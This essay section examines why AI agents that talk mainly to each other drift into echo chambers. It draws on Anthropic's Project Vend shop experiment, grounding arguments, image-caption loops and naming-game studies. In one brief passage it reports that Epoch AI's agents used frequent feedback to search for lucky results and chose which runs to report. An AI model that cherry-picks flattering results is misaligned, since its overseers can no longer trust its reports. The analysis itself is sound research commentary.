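Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude models managed a shop in Anthropic's offices. One model, called Claudius, ran the shop, and another, called Seymour Cash, was its chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. The two discussed strategy in their own channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agents could have checked their ideas against the shop's customers, suppliers and bank balance.

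Anthropic confirms that staff sometimes woke up to find the two agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of eternal transcendence. In one exchange, the agents celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. Anthropic compares these conversations to the "spiritual bliss" state of two Claude models left alone.

The shop was an open system, but the conversation between its managers could be closed for hours at a time. Few people order snacks in the middle of the night, so there was probably little new business to discuss, yet the agents kept replying to each other. The sales figures didn't ground the conversation, because the agents could repeat the $527 as part of the celebration without having to base any decision on it.

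The business improved during this phase, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic eventually stopped most of the spiritual talk with firmer prompts. A system that makes money may therefore still contain an echo chamber, because an agent's surroundings can contain plenty of evidence that has no effect on a particular conversation.

### Which features of the feedback mattered

None of these projects varied one feature of its feedback at a time, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. Independent feedback seems to have been important in the shop. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree. They cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Seymour Cash was supposed to improve Claudius's decisions, but both agents used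 the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, had many of the same blind spots.

A source outside the group isn't necessarily independent of it. DeVilling warns against searches that only return the model's existing position in other words. Such a search would give the same result if the agents were wrong, and so would a code test that passes whatever the program does.

Agents also need feedback on the right thing. After Seymour Cash took over, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it all $10. Anyone counting only discounts would have seen a success and missed the money the agents were still giving away.

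Frequent feedback makes it easier to recover from a bad idea. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate can cost almost nothing, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In Co-Scientist's tests of drug combinations, cells needed 72 to 96 hours of exposure before the effect could be measured. An agent that waited four days for each result could revise its ideas about 90 times a year, although a laboratory can test many drugs in parallel. A proof checker might reject 90 attempts in an afternoon. But more tests can also give agents more chances to select flattering results. Epoch AI's agents had frequent feedback and used some of it to look for lucky results.

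This is why it matters whether agents have to act on what they find. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius could search the web, but it tended to answer requests with a low price and an unrealistic delivery date. In the second phase, the prompt required it to check both with its research tools first. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. Prices and waiting times went up, but both became more realistic. The tools improved at the same time, so the requirement may not account for all of the improvement. Still, access to documents alone was also not enough in Shin's debates.

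Meeting requirements like these doesn't take a more intelligent agent. Epoch AI could use software to record every training run and calculate the average score, instead of letting each agent choose which runs to report. The agents could still repeat a useless method as often as they liked, but the extra runs would make it clearer that the method doesn't work.

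## Whether images, sensors and bodies supply the missing grounding

Some facts can reach an agent's software only through a camera or another sensor. Many current models accept images as well as text, and some control robots. Whether this gives them the grounding that text alone lacks depends on where the images come from and how much the agents rely on them. It also depends on what "grounding" means, because philosophers use the word for a different problem.

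### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, not only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his best-known thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A learner who knows no language has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out which word refers to horses.

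*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a similar argument about language models. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

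Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Training text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn the relation.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't prove that the words mean anything to them, but it does weaken the octopus thought experiment as a prediction of what models can do. However, the octopus had a much harder task, because it had read only two people's messages, while a large model has probably read thousands of accounts of bear attacks.

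### Thinking and referring without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being that had never had senses could still think. It could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or think "I think, therefore I am". Some philosophers and psychologists hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

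If such a being could also exchange text, it could think about particular things in the world. For example, reading many sentences about Barack Obama would connect it to Obama himself, because people wrote his name because of earlier uses that go back to him. Chalmers accepts that the being would not fully understand "red", much like someone who has spent their whole life in a black-and-white room. The argument doesn't show that language models think, and removes only one reason for denying that they do.

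Adding images made little difference to text tasks in Chalmers's examples. The text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardised tests such as law exams. Other research suggests that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in almost the same way as models also trained on images.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a related conclusion with different reasoning. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the important one here is referential grounding, a connection between something inside the system and the thing it is about. Images don't guarantee this connection, because a model trained on pictures and captions learns which pictures and captions tend to go together, and these associations could be just more statistical patterns.

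A text-only model might have the connection anyway, especially if people rated its answers and its developers trained it on the ratings. If raters consistently reward true statements about whales, then whales have influenced the model through the raters' knowledge of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a causal history of this kind can be enough for a model's words to refer to things, but they don't claim that it gives the model understanding.

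The disagreement is largely about whether a connection to the world counts as grounding if it passes through other people. In everyday life we usually assume it does. Most people can talk about Antarctica though they know it only from books, photographs and other people.

### Meaning and new facts are separate questions

A group of models could use words with full meaning and still learn nothing new about the world. Two people in a windowless room can understand every word of a conversation about rain but can't tell whether it is raining. Even though a rain gauge understands nothing, they could find out from its readings.

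The replies to Harnad's problem therefore don't identify a source of new information for agents that talk only to each other. If human ratings connected a model's words to whales, they did so during training, and the weights stay fixed while the agents talk. That connection helps explain how the agents can discuss whales, but they can't use it to find out where any whale is today.

### Seven hundred loops of pictures and captions

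A picture can also fail to bring in facts. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a short text, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and that description became the prompt for the next picture. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied opening texts, at each of seven LLaVA temperature settings from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

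One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures moved from what looked like a politician to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious room decorated in red. Hintze and colleagues call the results of all the runs "visual elevator music" and sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palaces, city streets at night and country villages.

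Higher temperatures made each description differ more from the one before, but the runs still ended with similar subjects. The size of these changes levelled off after about 20 rounds. Hintze and colleagues also ran every combination of four image generators and four describing models 40 times each, and the pictures again ended up in clusters of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the image generator for only 0.2%.

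The number 12 is uncertain because the sorting method, *k*-means, divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher requests, and the usual rule for choosing the number is rough. Oddly, the rule gave between 14 and 20 groups for each temperature separately but fewer for all of them together. Some groups are also very broad, such as the one for landscapes and animals. Hintze and colleagues go too far in describing the endpoints as nearly identical.

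The lighthouses may also be partly due to the instructions, which were to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". This wording could easily lead LLaVA to describe an ordinary coast as a stormy one. Repeating the experiment with instructions to give a plain list of objects would help to show how much of the drift came from the wording.

Information also drifts when people pass it along a chain. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments from the 1930s in which stories retold from memory came to fit what the tellers expected.

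Models that exchange generated pictures as well as words still get no new information about the world, because Stable Diffusion computes each picture from a sentence, its weights and random numbers. If a storm destroyed every lighthouse tonight, the models would produce the same pictures of lighthouses tomorrow.

The loop is also a cleaner example of the data processing inequality than most debates, because each model receives only the latest picture or description. Whatever LLaVA leaves out of its 50-word description is lost, and the image generator has to fill the gap with something typical of its training data. The inequality explains why the loop can't recover the prime minister except by luck, but it doesn't explain why the loop ends with a palace.

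Starting from a real photograph doesn't solve the problem. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) began some loops with photographs of people showing different emotions. Only the first description could draw on the photograph directly, so the photograph supplied evidence just once, like the document at the start of a closed debate. From the second round onwards, the similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75, where 1 means identical by the measure used.

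Newer image generators can repeat motifs even without a loop. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows three pictures of marriage by GPT-Image-2, in which wedding rings and hearts recur. GPT-Image-2's pictures of freedom repeat open arms or released birds. Another model depicted the same ideas differently, so these motifs are tendencies of GPT-Image-2 and the subjects don't require them.

### What a live camera and a body add

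If every tenth picture in the loop came from a live camera on a real cliff, LLaVA's descriptions would depend on whether the lighthouse was still standing and whether there was a storm. The system might still drift towards palaces between photographs, but each new photograph would add facts that redrawing could not supply.

A body lets a system choose what to observe. A fixed camera can't see behind a lighthouse, but a robot can walk round it, or push the door to find out whether it is locked. These are small experiments, like the larger ones the laboratory ran for Co-Scientist. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. A body can still be very useful for finding out what state those things are in.

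### How agents with different views can agree on words

If several agents watch the same scene from different places, each has evidence that the others lack. Collective predictive coding is a theory of how they could combine that evidence. In ordinary predictive coding, a brain or program constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. In the collective version, a shared word helps each member of a group predict its own observations.

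*Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) proposed this as a hypothesis about how human language forms. It uses a different naming game from the one in which language models choose arbitrary letters, because here each word has to fit what an agent perceives:

1. Two agents look at the same object from different positions. Each has already sorted its own observations into private categories and given each category a word.
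2. The speaker proposes a word at random, favouring words whose categories fit its own view.
3. The listener checks the word against its own view. It always accepts a word that fits at least as well as its current one, and it accepts a word that fits half as well half the time.
4. The listener updates its categories, and the agents swap roles.

If *z* is the listener's perception, *w* its current word and *w*′ the proposed word, the probability of accepting is

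min(1, *p*(*z* | *w*′) / *p*(*z* | *w*))

Suppose the speaker's view favours "apple" over "pear" by 3 to 1, while the listener's view favours "pear" by 2 to 1. If both words were equally likely beforehand, the two views together favour "apple" by 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

The game gives the same figure. A listener that uses "pear" hears "apple" 75% of the time and accepts it half the time, so it switches in 37.5% of exchanges. A listener that uses "apple" hears "pear" 25% of the time and always accepts it. Over many exchanges, the listener uses "apple" 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 60% of the time. A listener that accepted every word would use "apple" 75% of the time, which reflects only the speaker's view.

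The agents combine their evidence correctly without exchanging their images or probabilities. The result is exact only while their categories stay fixed, but in practice they learn the categories as they combine the evidence.

In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) ran two experiments to test what communication adds. In the first, two agents saw different noisy, two-dimensional projections of 256 three-dimensional points from four categories. In the second, they saw ten scanned fruits and vegetables through cameras at different angles. The table shows how well the agents' words matched the true categories, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column shows how often the two agents used the same word for the same fruit or vegetable.

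| How agents treated each other's words | Points | Fruit and vegetables | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed each word against their own view | 0.916 | 0.834 | 93.1% |
| Accepted every word | 0.466 | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| Did not communicate | 0.653 | 0.549 | 10.7% |
| One central program used both agents' perceptions | 0.908 | 0.843 | 98.7% |

Communication clearly helped agents that weighed each word against what they saw, bringing them close to the central program's accuracy. In the first experiment, agents that accepted every word did worse than agents that never communicated, and in the second they did no better. They agreed with each other much more than the silent agents did, but their words were no more informative about the objects.

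Like the three witnesses at the bridge, each agent learned what the other had seen, but talking added no facts to the group's total.

The agents were small statistical models, not language models, and they exchanged numbers. The set-up made their task easier because the software ensured that both agents were looking at the same object, and the number of available words equalled the number of true categories. The scores cover only the training images.

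*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extended the naming game to groups of three or more. Taniguchi and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which up to 16 agents talked in random pairs. At every group size, agents did better on average when they communicated than when they didn't, but they started with a common set of labels, and agreement did not rise steadily with group size.

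These results show that the mechanism can work, but they don't show that human language arose this way. If it did, ordinary text already contains the pooled perceptions of many people, which would support Chalmers's view that language can connect a reader to the world.

### Sixty words about each view

Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, ran a similar test with models that process images and language. Two to six agents each saw one view of a scene, such as a room, a street or a robot's workbench. Each read a question and wrote one message of about 60 words. Another copy of the model, which saw no images, read the messages and chose an answer. They mainly compared this setup with a single copy that saw every view.

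The collection has 10,007 questions, and two large models were each used to check which could be answered without images or from one view alone. On the questions that needed at least one image, using messages instead of images usually lowered scores by less than four percentage points. LLaVA-OneVision did slightly better with messages than with images in one comparison (32.2% versus 30.7%).

The models that saw everything also did badly, with accuracy between 29% and 39% on these questions. The small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the messages contained most of what mattered.

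The comparison also doesn't directly show what the messages added to one agent's view. The best clue is how a smaller Qwen model did on the questions that one of the large models, also from the Qwen family, could not reliably answer from any single view. The smaller model got 25.9% of these right from messages and 34.8% from all the images. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so if most questions had four options, the messages may have added very little.

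More discussion didn't reliably help. On the questions that needed images, the small Qwen model scored 29.1% when each agent wrote once and 28.2% after four rounds. The best permitted method, in which agents questioned each other, scored 31.2%. With only 677 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance, but there is no sign that repeating descriptions makes up for a missing view. Chaudhuri and Ghosh suggest that agents were crowding their messages with claims about views they couldn't see.

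Training the agents to write useful messages worked better, raising accuracy from 28.7% to 34.7% while keeping messages within the word limit on average. The model that saw everything scored 38.7%. Before training, the agents tended to caption their own view regardless of the question. Afterwards, their messages began with the relevant spatial relation and named landmarks that other agents could probably see.

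Models can struggle to combine views even when they don't need to talk to each other. *MaRiO* (Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gave single models views from two or three positions and asked 3,255 questions about where things were. People answered 73.2% correctly, and the best of the 23 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.7%. Nearly all the models did worse with three views than with two. Questions about movement and navigation were especially hard, which is a bad sign for agents with bodies, though newer models may do better.

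### Whether image training changes the mistakes

Multimodal training could also help a group if it made the models' mistakes less alike, so that one model could catch another's error. The evidence for this is indirect.

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested models on the same knowledge in text and in pictures. Correctness on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5. By the formula for correlated votes, two answers with a correlation of 0.4 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Asking a model in both forms may therefore provide a partly separate check, but this doesn't show that two multimodal models make different mistakes.

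*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' errors on ordinary text with their errors on pictures of the same text. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of the total with text to 16.7% with pictures, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. Presenting text as a picture apparently makes models worse at arithmetic without changing which facts they get wrong.

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) trained models on additional overlap between images and text, which largely reduced the errors that came from misreading images. The remaining errors could still be the same in every copy of a model.

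Training on images does not always bring a model's judgement closer to people's. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), two text-only DeepSeek models matched people's ratings of error severity better than GPT-4o and Doubao did, although the latter two can process images. This held even when the people had seen the images.

None of these studies directly tests whether multimodal training weakens an echo chamber. Researchers could start with one language model, train one version on images and another on extra text, and have copies of each talk among themselves. They would then measure how often the copies make the same errors and how quickly their conversations narrow. Repeating the test with live photographs, generated pictures and no pictures would separate the effect of training from the effect of new evidence.

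### What a camera can't fix

Two cameras don't provide two independent judgements if copies of the same model interpret both images. Suppose two delivery robots approach a puddle from opposite sides, and their shared model tends to mistake still water for dark tarmac. The images differ, but both robots report a dry road, and a third robot using the same model would probably do the same.

Models with different names may still share errors. Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same base architecture share more errors, and one of the models that Redmond and colleagues tested, a version of LLaVA-OneVision, is built on Qwen2. Chaudhuri and Ghosh suspected that models from one family also share visual blind spots, but the evidence is mixed. Their small Qwen model lost 10.0 points by relying on messages when a larger Qwen model had selected the questions, and only 2.2 points when an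 InternVL model had. The small InternVL model lost almost the same amount either way.

A model can also receive an image and make little use of it. When Redmond and colleagues removed one or all of the views, the proprietary models got worse. The open-source models' scores changed only slightly, and on some questions they matched or beat chance with no images. These models seem to have relied on which answers looked likely, so better cameras would not have helped them much.

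What other agents write can compete with what an agent sees. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) added misleading text to 50 scenes. The model gave the wrong answer the test was designed to elicit in 44 scenes without the text and 49 with it. That increase is uncertain after correction for the number of comparisons, and the text didn't come from another agent. With the text, the model acknowledged the misleading cue in 43 answers, up from 7, but usually followed it anyway, so an agent that mentions another agent's claim hasn't necessarily checked it.

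An agent that can't see a scene can't check another agent's claims about it. In one of Chaudhuri and Ghosh's examples, an agent correctly saw an orange and a green line but wrongly connected the two. The agent that chose the answer had no image, so it accepted the mistake. In another example, two agents described the same object from different sides, and the final agent counted it twice.

One easy precaution is to have each agent record what it sees before it reads any messages, and to keep that record unchanged. If another agent later persuades it to abandon a correct observation, the record will still show that they disagreed, and somebody can look again.
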